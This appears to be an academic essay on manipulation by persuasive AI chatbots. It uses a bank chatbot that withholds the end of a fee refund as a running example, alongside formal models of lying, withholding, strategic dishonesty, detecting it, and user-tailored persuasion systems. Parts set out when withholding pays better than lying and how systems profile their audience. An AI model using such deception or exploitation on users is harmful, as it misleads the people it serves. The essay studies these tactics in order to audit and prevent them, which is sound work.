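Neither account measures success by agreement. Two people who share a false premise can follow all the rules of discussion and still reach an unjustified conclusion. A pragma-dialectician can reply that people who disagree can find the truth only by testing one another's claims. That is often so, but not when one side already has the answer on record, as when a bank has the terms of a customer's refund on file.

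The epistemic test is weaker at judging a speaker's conduct, because a threat made alongside a sound argument does not make the argument any less sound. Omissions are also hard to judge, because it is unclear whose evidence should count. A customer who knows only that the bank refunds F's fee may be justified in choosing F, but the bank, which knows that the refund stops after a year, would not be justified in drawing the same conclusion. The omission fails the test only if the speaker's knowledge counts as evidence.

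### A conversation about two funds

Suppose the bank has told its chatbot to sell F. As before, F charges 0.5% a year and G charges 0.2%, both track the same index, and F's refund lasts one year. The conversation has six turns.

1. The customer says that she has £10,000 to invest for ten years, and asks for advice on choosing between F and G.
2. The chatbot says that it is happy to help. It recommends F, because F tracks the index and the bank refunds the fee for new customers.
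3. The customer objects that G charges less. She adds that this won't matter if the refund lasts all ten years, as she assumes it does.
4. The chatbot replies that, on her assumption, F will cost her nothing and G will cost her £200.
5. The customer asks whether F will grow as fast as G.
6. The chatbot remarks that only a complete beginner would ask that. It then says that the funds should earn about the same before fees, because they track the same index.

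| Turn | Rules of critical discussion | Dialogue type and critical questions | Epistemic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Passes | Passes, and sets up an advising dialogue | No argument to assess |
| 2. Recommendation | Passes, since it offers relevant reasons | Fails, since selling replaces advice | Fails, since G tracks the index too and the refund covers one year in ten |
| 3. Objection | Passes | Passes, since it raises an alternative | Good reason for G, but no support for the assumption |
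| 4. Comparison | Breaks none of the ten rules | Fails as advice, but could pass in open persuasion | Fails, since the assumption is false |
| 5. Question | Passes | Passes | No argument to assess |
| 6. Jibe and answer | Fails, since the jibe discourages doubt | Fails, since the jibe doesn't help an adviser's client | Passes, since the reason supports the answer |

The tests disagree most about the fourth turn. Parties to a discussion may argue from what the other side has granted, and the chatbot never asserts that the refund lasts. Walton could also allow this in a declared persuasion dialogue, although an adviser should have corrected the customer. The argument fails the epistemic test whatever the conversation was for, because its conclusion depends on a falsehood, and F would really cost her £450.

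Pragma-dialecticians have another principle that might apply here. Oswald (2023) explains in *Pragmatics for argumentation* that they adapted Paul Grice's maxims of conversation into a ban on insincere and irrelevant moves, among others. A human adviser who knew the refund terms would seem to break this ban. It is less clear whether a chatbot can be insincere.

The sixth turn passes only the epistemic test. Its answer is correct and well supported, but the jibe may leave the customer too embarrassed to ask her next question, which might have been about the refund.

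### Manipulation as the violation of norms

Each of these tests finds faults in the way someone argues, which suggests a simple definition of manipulation as the violation of argumentative norms. The argument for it can be set out in four steps:

1. A speaker manipulates a listener if and only if the speaker wins the listener's acceptance by impairing the listener's ability to judge a claim on its merits.
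2. The norms of argument require from a speaker everything that a listener needs in order to judge a claim on its merits, and nothing more.
3. So a speaker impairs this ability if and only if the speaker breaks a norm.
4. So a speaker manipulates a listener if and only if the speaker wins acceptance by breaking a norm.

The first premise is a version of the idea that manipulation impairs judgement. The second resembles van Eemeren and Garssen's claim that their rules contain, in principle, all the standards needed to resolve a disagreement on its merits. The definition would be very useful to an auditor, who could look for broken rules in a transcript without working out what the speaker intended.

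One objection to treating every broken norm of argument as manipulation is that honest people commit fallacies. Someone may recommend a fund to a friend because it has done well for three years, sincerely believing that this shows it will keep doing well. The argument is poor and may persuade the friend, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A defender could accept the odd result and say that manipulation needs no intention, as Kenton and colleagues do for language agents. It seems better to also require that the speaker knows they are breaking a norm or doesn't care whether they are. Breaking a norm is then necessary for manipulation but not sufficient.

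Van Eemeren and Garssen observe that speakers who know a move is unreasonable sometimes disguise it, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake has no reason to. Disguise is therefore some evidence that the speaker knew the move was unreasonable. An auditor can look for repetition in a chatbot's arguments. If the chatbot keeps making the same bad argument because its training rewards sales, the argument is not an honest mistake.

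The opposite problem is a manipulator who breaks no rule in any single move. The bank's one-sided case is an example, as long as the chatbot gives relevant reasons and answers every question, because none of the ten rules requires it to volunteer that the refund stops. Breakey's case of Anna and Bob has the same structure.

The best reply is that some norms apply to a whole dialogue. Walton's test for shifts already works this way. Another such rule might require an adviser to mention, before the customer decides, any fact it knows that the customer would probably count against the recommendation. A conversation that ends without the fact breaks this rule, even if no single turn does. Breakey's discussion suggests some sensible limits. A persuader needn't repeat what the listener already knows, but hiding a fact in the fine print still counts as suppression.

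Breakey rejects the kind of defense a bank might offer here, that customers can read the terms for themselves. He replies that people don't know what they don't know. Persuaders usually present themselves as frank and well informed, which gives listeners little reason to look further. He also proposes a "sunlight test", which a method of persuasion fails if it works only while the listener doesn't understand it. The silence about the refund clearly fails this test.

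Rules for whole dialogues make the auditor's job harder because a transcript may not show what the speaker knew or what kind of conversation the parties thought they were having. Formal models can make such rules more exact, but someone still has to supply the missing information.

A third objection is that some manipulation contains no argument. A chatbot might tell the customer that she has a rare gift for investing, and she might choose F because she feels pleased with herself. If the flattery is the chatbot's answer to "why F?", it breaks the relevance rule, which allows only argument in defence of a position. Flattery can also spoil persuasion that includes a good argument. *Arguing Without Trying to Persuade?* (Micheli, 2012) quotes Ralph Johnson, who describes rational persuasion as working through the reasons cited "and those alone".

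But flattery that comes before anyone has made a claim doesn't defend anything, and norms of argument broad enough to cover it would also apply to wearing smart clothes to a job interview. It is more sensible to restrict the thesis to influence through argument. There, manipulation plausibly does require a broken norm, sometimes one that governs the whole dialogue, and a speaker who knows about the breach or doesn't care. Flattery and catchy jingles need another account, such as trickery or pressure. Breakey thinks manipulation by selective argument is more worrying than these everyday influences because the listener can't escape it by stopping to think, as the manipulator has already interfered with the material the listener would be thinking about.

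### Whether a chatbot can be a party

All this assumes parties who advance and defend positions. A language model may not believe anything it says, but most of the rules concern public commitments, which need not match beliefs. A program can record these commitments, so an auditor could catch a chatbot that called the refund permanent and later denied saying so. *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models*, by Snaith and Wells, presents preliminary work on using a formal dialogue game to regulate what a model says in a long conversation.

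Responsibility is harder to attribute to a program. Tanner Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the capacity to track and adapt to linguistic norms, from norm-responsibility, the capacity to own commitments and be accountable for them. In Leighton's view, language models are highly norm-sensitive but have no norm-responsibility.

*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the work of Jürgen Habermas, who grounds moral norms in discussion among people who can give and question reasons. On this account, chatbots aren't proper communicative agents because, although they adapt to what users type, they don't reflect on the norms they act on or change course in response. They still affect the agency of the people who talk to them. Neri Marsili is less categorical, arguing that machine utterances satisfy some conceptions of assertion better than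 others.

The practical answer is to hold the bank responsible for what its chatbot says. A clerk who reads out a script without believing it still speaks for the bank, and the customer is entitled to ask the bank to justify what the clerk said. The ban on insincerity can be adapted in the same way. An auditor can check whether the chatbot's answer conflicted with the refund terms the bank had given it, instead of asking whether the chatbot believed that F would cost nothing.

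*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) concludes that an agent can keep up a convincing dialogue without knowing what it is talking about. An auditor can therefore infer little about a chatbot's understanding from its fluency, which is a good reason to judge it by its moves. The paper also links language models' weaknesses as evaluators to their poor grasp of context. A bank should be careful, then, about using one model to audit another, particularly for hidden shifts from advising to selling, which nobody can recognise without knowing the context.

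*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes that language models act as "reasonable parrots", which would raise doubts, rebut arguments and offer alternatives, as participants in a critical discussion should, rather than try to persuade people of a decision. They would also support their own claims with evidence. In the conversation about the funds, a reasonable parrot would have questioned the customer's assumption about the refund.

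The bank's chatbot can't be a party to a critical discussion while its instructions are to sell F. A party must give up a position that it has failed to defend, but the chatbot will go on recommending F however badly the argument goes. Giving it beliefs would not help, because a human salesperson under the same instructions has beliefs and would still be unable to concede.

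## Formal models of withheld and dishonest arguments

A rule that advisers must mention any fact that would change the customer's mind requires a way to identify those facts. Argument graphs can do this by showing when leaving out an argument changes what a reasonable listener should accept. Researchers have combined these graphs with logics of belief and intention to define dishonesty and to work out when it benefits the speaker.

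### The refund that ended

In the fund example, b ("F costs more than G and tracks the same index") attacks a ("choose F"), and c ("new customers have F's fee refunded") attacks b. Now suppose the bank has closed the offer, so a new argument d ("the refund ended last month") attacks c. The chatbot knows all four arguments, but the customer will learn of d only if the chatbot mentions it.

The table applies Dung's test round by round, with and without d.

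| Round | With d (d → c → b → a) | Without d (c → b → a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {d} | {c} |
| 2 | {b, d} | {a, c} |
| 3 | {b, d}, no change | {a, c}, no change |

A customer who knows all four arguments should therefore reject F, while one who has never heard of d should accept it.

The chatbot can leave the customer without d in several ways:

- It can state something false. The customer asks whether the refund is still open, and the chatbot says yes.
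- It can use an argument that it knows fails. The chatbot says that the bank launched a refund for new customers in the spring. This is true, and would normally be a good reason to expect the refund, but the chatbot knows that the offer has ended.
- It can withhold. The customer has seen an old advertisement and brings up the refund herself. The chatbot doesn't correct her and recommends F.

The customer ends up with much the same graph each time, because the graph doesn't show who supplied an argument or what the speaker knew. To distinguish these cases, a model has to include the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

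### Definitions of lying and withholding

*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reviews definitions in modal logic, which adds operators for notions such as belief to ordinary logic. Bᵢp means that speaker i believes p, Cᵢⱼp means that i tells listener j that p, and Iᵢp means that i intends to make p true. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The table gives three definitions that Chiaki Sakama and co-workers proposed in 2010, with p standing for "the refund is still open".

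| Act | Definition | The chatbot's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Cᵢⱼp ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp | Says the refund is open, believing that it has ended |
| Intentional bullshit | Cᵢⱼp ∧ ¬Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp | Says the refund is open, with no belief either way |
| Withholding | ¬Cᵢⱼ¬p ∧ Bᵢ¬p ∧ IᵢBⱼp | Believes the refund has ended, and doesn't say so |

In each case the speaker intends the listener to believe p. A statement can be a lie even if the listener doesn't believe it or it turns out to be true. If the bank had reopened the offer without updating the chatbot's records, the chatbot would still be lying by saying the refund was open.

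In a half-truth, the speaker says something true and expects the listener to draw the usual conclusion from it, although the speaker believes that conclusion is false. The remark about the refund launched in the spring is an example. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2015) defines lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths within one logic, which makes them easier to compare.

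Deception is harder to define because it also depends on the listener. The criteria that Heidenreich draws from philosophy require that deception succeed and that the deceiver supply the evidence that misleads the listener. None of the modal definitions in the review meets every criterion. Some omit the requirement about evidence, so a chatbot could count as deceiving a customer who got a false belief from a friend.

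Heidenreich considers the definition of withholding complete, but it doesn't require that speaking up would have made a difference. A chatbot that hoped to mislead a customer would count as withholding even if she had already read that the refund was no longer available. An argument graph can fill this gap by showing whether d would change the status of a for that customer.

A more computational approach treats a dishonest speaker as arguing from an altered copy of its own knowledge. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* characterises lying, bullshitting and withholding through a form of reasoning that searches for facts to add or remove. In the version Heidenreich describes, the speaker starts with knowledge K, removes a set J and adds a set of disinformation I, which leaves (K \ J) ∪ I. A liar adds at least one statement it believes false. A bullshitter adds only statements it has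 no belief about. A withholder adds nothing, like the silent chatbot, which only removes d.

Sakama ranks truth first, then withholding information, then bullshit, then lying, because a speaker does best to depart from its real beliefs as little as possible. A liar also has to keep later statements consistent with the lie. A program built to sell and to avoid being caught would therefore have good reason to try withholding information before it resorts to bullshit or lies.

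### When dishonesty pays

*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama 2012) models a debate in which players may use false or inaccurate arguments to win. *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (Sakama 2013) presents a later version that builds the arguments from explicit facts and rules. The players take turns, each new claim must defeat the one before it, and a player who has no reply loses.

In Sakama's example, a prosecutor says a suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence answers that there is no evidence. The prosecutor produces an eyewitness, and the defence objects that it was too dark to see. With no honest reply left, the prosecutor claims the witness saw the suspect by the light from the victim's apartment, despite knowing that the light was broken.

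Sakama grades claims by how they relate to the player's own beliefs:

- **Credible:** the player believes both the conclusion and the reason given for it.
- **Misleading:** the player believes the conclusion, but not for the reason given.
- **Incredible:** the conclusion holds on some coherent readings of what the player knows, but not on all of them.
- **Incorrect:** the player doesn't believe the conclusion, but could hold it without contradiction.
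- **False:** the conclusion contradicts what the player believes.

The prosecutor's last claim is incorrect. It isn't false in this sense, because the prosecutor had no view about the darkness until the defence mentioned it. Sakama advises a player without an honest reply to prefer an incredible claim to an incorrect one, and an incorrect claim to a false one. Misleading claims don't help a player win, since the player could reach the same conclusion honestly.

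Sakama also shows that every claim is credible if neither player relies on default assumptions, which people take for granted until they learn otherwise. Dishonesty in this game therefore depends on exceptions, such as a light that doesn't work because it is broken. The refund is similar because people assume an advertised offer is still open. But players can argue only from rules they already have or have heard from their opponent, so the result doesn't cover claims that players simply make up.

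Another result is that an honest player always wins if it starts out knowing everything the opponent knows and more. Sakama concludes that a better-informed player has no reason to be dishonest. This offers no reassurance when someone has fixed the conclusion in advance, as the bank has by telling its chatbot to sell F. The bank knows everything the customer knows about the funds and also knows d, so an honest chatbot with the bank's knowledge could win by recommending G. It couldn't recommend F, because an honest player can make only credible claims, and "choose F" isn't credible to anyone who knows d.

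### Rules that make honesty the best strategy

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective outcome. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applies it to argument. Participants each have a private set of arguments and reveal as many as they like, all at the same time. A judge then applies Dung's test to the combined graph. The rules are strategy-proof if revealing all their arguments is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do.

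Rahwan and Larson assume that an outside verifier catches anyone who invents an argument, much as courts punish perjury. Participants can still hide arguments, which Rahwan and Larson call more insidious and "almost impossible to detect in practice". In their model, each participant wants as many of their own arguments accepted as possible.

In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé make the more realistic assumption that each participant cares about one "focal" argument. In their first example, which has the same shape as the fund graph, one participant holds the first and last arguments in a chain of four and wants the last accepted, which happens only if they hide the first. Applying Dung's test to whatever people reveal therefore doesn't make honesty the best strategy.

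Their main theorem is that honesty is best for everyone if and only if hiding arguments can never rescue a focal argument that would fail under full disclosure, whatever the other participants reveal. This is hard to check directly, so they also prove that a simpler condition is enough, namely that none of a participant's own arguments attacks the focal argument, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of arrows. The path from d to a has three, so the bank doesn't meet the condition.

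Failing it doesn't always make hiding an argument worthwhile. Suppose the bank has since cut F's fee below G's, which gives it an argument e that attacks b. Then a is acceptable whether or not the chatbot mentions d, so the bank gains nothing by hiding d.

Rahwan and Larson's earlier theorem requires that none of a participant's arguments attack one another, even indirectly. They present this condition as both necessary and sufficient, but they examine only one graph to prove necessity, and the claim can't hold for all graphs. For example, if a participant has only two arguments and one attacks the other, the participant gets one accepted by revealing both and can't do better by hiding either.

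Without the verifier, participants can also lie. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's simple condition must then also require that no argument a participant lacks would defend the focal argument, even indirectly. For example, if the bank had never offered a refund, inventing c would defend a against b. Most sales conversations probably fail this stricter condition, because some plausible falsehood would help the seller.

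In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same problem under one of Dung's less cautious kinds of acceptance. Awad, Caminada and colleagues study a related problem, which arises when groups combine their members' judgements of arguments, in *Pareto optimality and strategy-proofness in group argument evaluation*.

These conditions depend on which arguments people have, so a regulator can't bring them about just by telling everyone to reason well. But it can change what the customer knows, for instance by requiring banks to send customers the current refund terms before the conversation. If the customer then mentions d herself, the chatbot gains nothing by hiding it.

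### How hard it is to find a winning move

Choosing which arguments to reveal can be difficult. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) analyses a game in which the players share some rules and keep others private, and a player who passes loses. Deciding what to play at a given turn is NP-complete, which means that a player can quickly check whether a proposed move works, but no known method can quickly find one in every large case.

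*Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) examines games in which players add sets of arguments to a common graph. Players benefit from keeping their arguments private, because opponents can't plan for them. The paper also shows that a rule allowing only one argument per turn can leave a player without a reply, even if they have the arguments to win. A customer who must answer a chatbot one point at a time could have the same problem.

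The difficulty of the general problem gives customers little protection. A bank with three arguments has 8 possible selections, and one with 30 has about a billion, which a computer can still check. With 100 arguments there are about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one, but a seller doesn't need the best selection, since leaving out the most damaging fact may be enough.

### Detecting dishonesty and concealment

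One way to detect dishonesty is to look for conflicts among a speaker's own arguments. *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) uses the party game Mafia to criticise an earlier test of this type. In its example, a killer, a detective and a civilian are left, and each side tries to get an opponent eliminated. The killer falsely claims to be the detective. The test misses this lie because the killer never announces anything that contradicts it. The test can also wrongly accuse the civilian of dishonesty, because the civilian honestly suspects one player and then the other as new arguments come up.

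Arisaka and colleagues add two kinds of preference. Preferences within an agent rank arguments the agent knows are factual above the rest, so a bluff can't defeat a known fact. Preferences between agents favour the more trusted speaker when the facts don't settle a conflict.

An observer then looks at the arguments a speaker has just announced. The observer works out which of them are acceptable given everything said in public, and which the speaker would really accept given the facts the observer knows the speaker has. If acceptance leaves several possible outcomes, the observer compares them all. There are three possible findings:

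- **Dishonest:** none of the public outcomes matches any of the private ones.
- **Honest:** the outcomes match exactly, and the observer knows that every announced argument is factual.
- **Undecided:** anything else, including a partial mismatch that might come from withholding.

The observer's trust in the speaker can't rise after a finding of dishonesty, can't fall after a finding of honesty, and stays the same when the result is undecided.

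Suppose the chatbot only says "choose F", and the customer supplies the refund argument herself. An auditor who knows that the bank has d on file will find the chatbot dishonest, because "choose F" is acceptable given the public arguments but not given what the bank knows. The customer, who has never heard of d, can only be undecided about the chatbot's honesty, and will trust its next recommendation as much as this one. Detecting withheld information therefore requires access to the bank's records.

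Ştefan Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020), models the minds of both sides more fully. He defines deception as intending to make a target believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. The deceiver needs a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what the target believes and wants.

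Sarkadi describes three models. In one, a car dealer deceives a buyer to make a sale. In another, a suspect tries to get an interrogator to believe a made-up story. In the third, a deceiver estimates its chance of success from the target's trust, its own skill as a communicator and its uncertainty about the target's mind. Very sceptical agents in this third model are prone to unintended deception, which means they are deceived although nobody tried to deceive them, possibly because they take true statements for lies and conclude the opposite. Telling customers to distrust every chatbot may therefore protect them poorly.

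Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, define manipulation as deliberately using another agent as an instrument and making sure to conceal this. Their logic has an operator for deliberately bringing something about and can also express coercion, persuasion and deception. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022) keeps essentially the same definition in another logic, called KBE.

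Leturc and Bonnet prove the 2020 logic sound and complete, meaning its rules of proof yield exactly the statements that are true in all its models. The proof ensures that conclusions drawn from the logic's definition of manipulation follow from it, but it doesn't show that the definition is right. The definition requires concealment, so, like Susser and colleagues' account, it excludes Mike's announced guilt trip. It also requires the effect to be deliberate, so it excludes a sales model that misleads customers by accident.

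### A test that compares two graphs

An auditor could test for withholding without determining what the speaker intended. The following test is an illustration, not a published result. The auditor draws one graph of the arguments the user has at the end of the conversation, and another of all the arguments the system had available. A conversation fails the test if the persuasion goal is acceptable in the user's graph but not in the system's. The fund conversation fails because its goal, a, is among the acceptable arguments in the user's graph, {a, c}, but not among those in the system's, {b, d}.

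Some manipulation passes this test. Suppose the refund never ended, so that F really is the better buy and a is acceptable in both graphs. The customer's late husband banked there for forty years, and the chatbot tells her that he would be hurt to see her money go elsewhere. She chooses F out of guilt. The two graphs give the same result for F, but the remark counts as manipulative under most of the accounts.

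The test also fails some innocent omissions. Suppose the refund has ended, but the customer's employer has promised to pay the fees on any fund she picks. She doesn't mention this, but she tells the chatbot that she isn't interested in refunds, so it doesn't tell her that the refund has ended. Her employer's promise defeats b in her graph, which makes a acceptable. The system's graph lacks the promise, so the conversation fails the test even though d would have made no difference to her.

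The auditor can repair this by adding the withheld arguments to the customer's own graph, where a stays acceptable. But suppose the chatbot mentions the refund launched in the spring, and the connection drops before it can add that the offer has ended. If a customer without an employer's promise then buys F, the conversation fails even the repaired test. The missing argument mattered, but nobody concealed it. An auditor should therefore treat a failure as a reason to read the transcript, not as proof of manipulation.

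### Emotion, attention and time

Dung's test takes every argument in the graph into account, but people overlook some of them. A chatbot could mention the end of the refund as the thirty-eighth of forty true points about F. Both graphs would then contain d, and the conversation would pass the test, even though few customers would have noticed the point about the refund.

A graph also doesn't show whether the customer had a minute or a week to think. In a game where a player who passes loses, a customer who gives up because she is tired gets the same result as one who has no answer.

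Some models allow for limited resources. Federico Castagna's chapter in the same handbook describes reasoners who consider only a finite part of a graph. But these reasoners make only relevant moves and use no more arguments than they need to win. That is a reasonable model of a busy expert, but it poorly describes a customer whom a chatbot is trying to distract.

Emotions can change which arguments a person believes or checks, and an attack arrow can't represent this. Fear of missing an offer might make a customer accept c without asking whether the refund is still open. Sarkadi's models include trust but, as Sarkadi acknowledges, leave out how a deceiver might use the environment to influence its target. For example, a countdown clock beside the chat window can hurry a customer without adding an argument to the graph.

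## Chatbots that choose arguments to fit the user

An argument graph contains the arguments a chatbot could use, but it doesn't predict which of them will persuade a particular person. Anthony Hunter, Lisa Chalaguine, Emmanuel Hadoux and Sylwia Polberg, computer scientists mostly at University College London, built persuasion systems that add such predictions to the graph. Language models now converse better than these systems, but the systems are still worth studying because their designers wrote down every assumption about the user and the exact score each system is designed to maximise.

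### Beliefs, concerns and the choice of a reply

These chatbots model what a user believes and what matters to the user, which is called a concern. Hadoux and colleagues illustrate belief with a student who won't join a programme to stop smoking. The student may think that quitting will cause anxiety and weight loss, or that it will lead to overeating. Offering free yoga classes addresses the worry about anxiety, so the adviser has to guess which belief is the obstacle. Concerns also affect which argument works. A charity collector who stops a professor will probably do better to mention cancer research than hearing equipment, even if the professor believes that the hospital funds both.

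Their 2021 system argues about the £9,000 a year that most UK universities then charged in tuition fees. They built and ran it in five steps:

1. The researchers wrote 146 arguments, using material from newspapers and online forums. In some of the group's other studies, crowdworkers supplied the arguments.
2. They linked these arguments into two graphs, one for keeping the fees and one for abolishing them. Many arguments appear in both graphs and switch sides between them.
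3. They asked 80 people about each argument and recorded the whole spread of answers. An average would have hidden any split between people who strongly agreed and people who strongly disagreed.
4. Other participants labelled each argument with the concerns it touched, such as fairness or student finances. A further 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test, so that the program could predict a new user's ranking from personality and background.
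5. During a conversation, the user picks objections from a menu. Before each reply, the program simulates 1,000 ways the conversation might continue, and chooses the reply that leads to the best scores.

The score for a simulated conversation is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how well the program's arguments match the concerns that people like this user rank highly. The other is the user's predicted belief in the persuasion goal when the conversation ends.

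For example, suppose the goal is to keep the fees, and the user objects that they leave students with heavy debts. The program could reply with x, "graduates repay only once they earn enough", which concerns student finances, or with y, "abolishing fees would mean cuts elsewhere", which concerns government finances. Say the user's belief is 0.4 in the goal, 0.75 in the objection, 0.6 in x and 0.8 in y. Suppose also that 80% of similar people care more about student finances than government finances.

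| Step | Reply x | Reply y |
|---|---|---|
| The objection weakens the goal | 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The reply weakens the objection | 0.75 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.3 | 0.75 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.15 |
| The goal recovers | 0.1 + (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.73 | 0.1 + (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.865 |
| Match with concerns | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score | 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58 | 0.2 × 0.865 = 0.17 |

The program chooses x, although the user finds y more believable and y would do more for the goal if only belief counted. The rule for updating beliefs looks very optimistic, since few people's belief would rise from 0.4 to 0.73 after one exchange. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested rules of this kind against data. The program could still choose well if the rule ranks the replies correctly. But neither factor in the score depends on whether an argument is true.

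### The student fees experiment

To test the system, Hadoux and colleagues compared it with a baseline that used the same graphs but picked its counterarguments at random. The tailored system talked to 126 people and the baseline to 119. Participants rated their view of the fees on a slider from −3 to 3 before and after the conversation, and the program always argued for the opposite side.

On a six-point scale, the tailored system moved people towards its goal by 0.16 on average, and the baseline by 0.14. Only the tailored system's change was statistically significant (p = 0.018, against 0.836 for the baseline). Hadoux and colleagues call the gains modest but conclude that the tailored system is better at changing beliefs. The data don't establish this, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the two changes differ significantly.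 The gap between them was about 0.02, and the two groups' beliefs after the conversation did not differ significantly.

Any advantage the tailored system had may not have come from tailoring. The random baseline left an objection unanswered in 19% of its conversations, compared with 2% for the tailored system. In conversations where the program countered every objection, the baseline's average shift was larger than the tailored system's, at 0.20 against 0.17. Under Dung's test, users in these conversations should accept the goal, but more than a third of the tailored system's users in this group moved away from it.

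### Asking people what matters to them

An earlier experiment found a clearer benefit with a much simpler program. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) tried to persuade people to eat less meat. They asked 40 meat eaters for their reasons and grouped the answers into six common arguments, such as "it tastes good". They then collected counterarguments from meat eaters and vegetarians, and had other participants vote for those that best communicated their message.

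There were six types of counterargument. A direct counterargument rebuts the reason the person gave, and a suggestion proposes a way to change. The other four types describe good or bad consequences, either for the person or for others. When 100 meat eaters chose the counterarguments that appealed to them, they selected about half of those about consequences, a third of the suggestions and 6% of the direct counterarguments. People who mentioned health preferred counterarguments about consequences for themselves, and people who mentioned animals or the environment preferred those about consequences for others.

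The chatbot asked each user whether health or the environment mattered more. The tailored version then presented 12 arguments about that concern, while the baseline mixed health and environmental arguments. Before and after the chat, users rated how likely they were to cut down on meat, on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would". The tailored version raised this rating by an average of 0.64 points and the baseline by 0.20, with 50 people in each group. A second pair of chatbots annoyed users by asking "Why do you eat meat then?" every time they agreed with an argument. In that pair, the average rise was 0.44 points for the tailored version and 0.10 for the baseline. Across both pairs, ten of the 100 people who used a baseline chatbot became less willing to cut down, compared with none of the 100 who used a tailored one.

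Users of the first pair of chatbots rejected about 3.5 of the 12 arguments whether or not the arguments matched their concern. People in the baseline group therefore seem to have accepted many arguments without seeing them as reasons to change. This is good evidence that persuasion depends on whether an argument is relevant to the user as well as whether the user believes it, though Chalaguine and colleagues measured intentions right after the chat, not what people later ate.

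Because the chatbot in the study selected arguments for their appeal, it never used direct rebuttals, which were unpopular. Someone who ate meat for the taste heard about cholesterol or deforestation instead. The researchers did not check whether the counterarguments were true, though they recognised that a popular argument might contain false information.

### Language models that profile their audience

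Hadoux and colleagues had to survey hundreds of people to build a user model for one topic. A language model can now produce a profile for any topic in seconds, although the result is a guess. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that does this before writing a persuasive essay. The system lists the positions the audience probably holds and the reasons behind them, the audience's values, and its "emotional triggers". A planner then divides the essay into subtopics and decides whether each should rely on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence. The system searches the web for support, writes a draft, and revises the weakest parts.

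For readers who think that hate speech is free speech, the profile includes a fear of government censorship and pride in founding principles. It also suggests ways to connect the argument to their values, such as arguing that hate speech silences minority views.

ARGUS outperformed four simpler methods when another language model simulated a sceptical reader and rated how far each essay would change that reader's mind. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, ARGUS averaged 7.75 out of 10, and the next best method averaged 7.55. Three students who ranked essays on 30 topics also preferred ARGUS on average, but their rankings agreed only weakly. Removing the audience profile reduced performance less than removing the planning or revision stage. Hu did not measure whether the essays changed any person's mind, so the practical value of the profile remains uncertain.

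In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used ordinary language models as simulated listeners. The models changed position more when a crude persuader only repeated that a claim was true, or false, than in response to GPT-5's arguments. This is a reason to be careful with simulated listeners, since a system tuned to persuade them could learn tactics that don't work on people.

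Moore and colleagues also asked real people for their level of belief after each of GPT-5's messages. Of the 84 people whose responses they grouped, 44 barely changed their level of belief. The other 40 changed theirs substantially early on and then partly reverted. A single measurement at the end would not capture this pattern, nor would a user model fixed at the start.

Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener whose beliefs form a network of probabilities, some of which rise or fall with each new claim. It resisted the crude persuader, but was barely better than ordinary language models at reproducing how particular people changed their beliefs. They warn that a good simulator could help people optimise manipulation as well as study it.

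*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuader that infers the user's beliefs, desires and intentions at each turn and uses them to choose its next strategy.

It is unclear how much tailoring adds to a good general message. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four studies with 1,788 participants in which personalised messages had more influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), however, cites other large studies in which tailoring added little, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also calls the results mixed.

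### Whether tailoring is manipulative

Tailoring can be objectionable even when it has little effect. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation, as its title suggests, but warns that a model that understands someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could use them to induce the behaviour it wants. One could go further and argue that tailoring is manipulative in itself:

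1. A tailored system selects an argument because it expects the argument to move this user.
2. An argument's power to move someone doesn't make it a good reason for that person.
3. Selecting arguments without regard to whether they give the listener good reasons is manipulative.
4. So tailored systems manipulate their users.

The third premise is close to Klenk's view that manipulators are indifferent to whether their methods reveal reasons. The usual reply is that good teachers and doctors also tailor what they say to the listener. A doctor may remind a father with a bad heart that his children are young, and hardly anyone would call this manipulation.

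The reply is right that the conclusion is too broad, and the mistake is in the first premise. The adviser in the smoking example expects the point about yoga and anxiety to persuade the student, but chooses it because it is relevant to the student's actual worry. If the student were worried about overeating instead, a conscientious adviser would drop the point about anxiety, even if it would still have persuaded the student.

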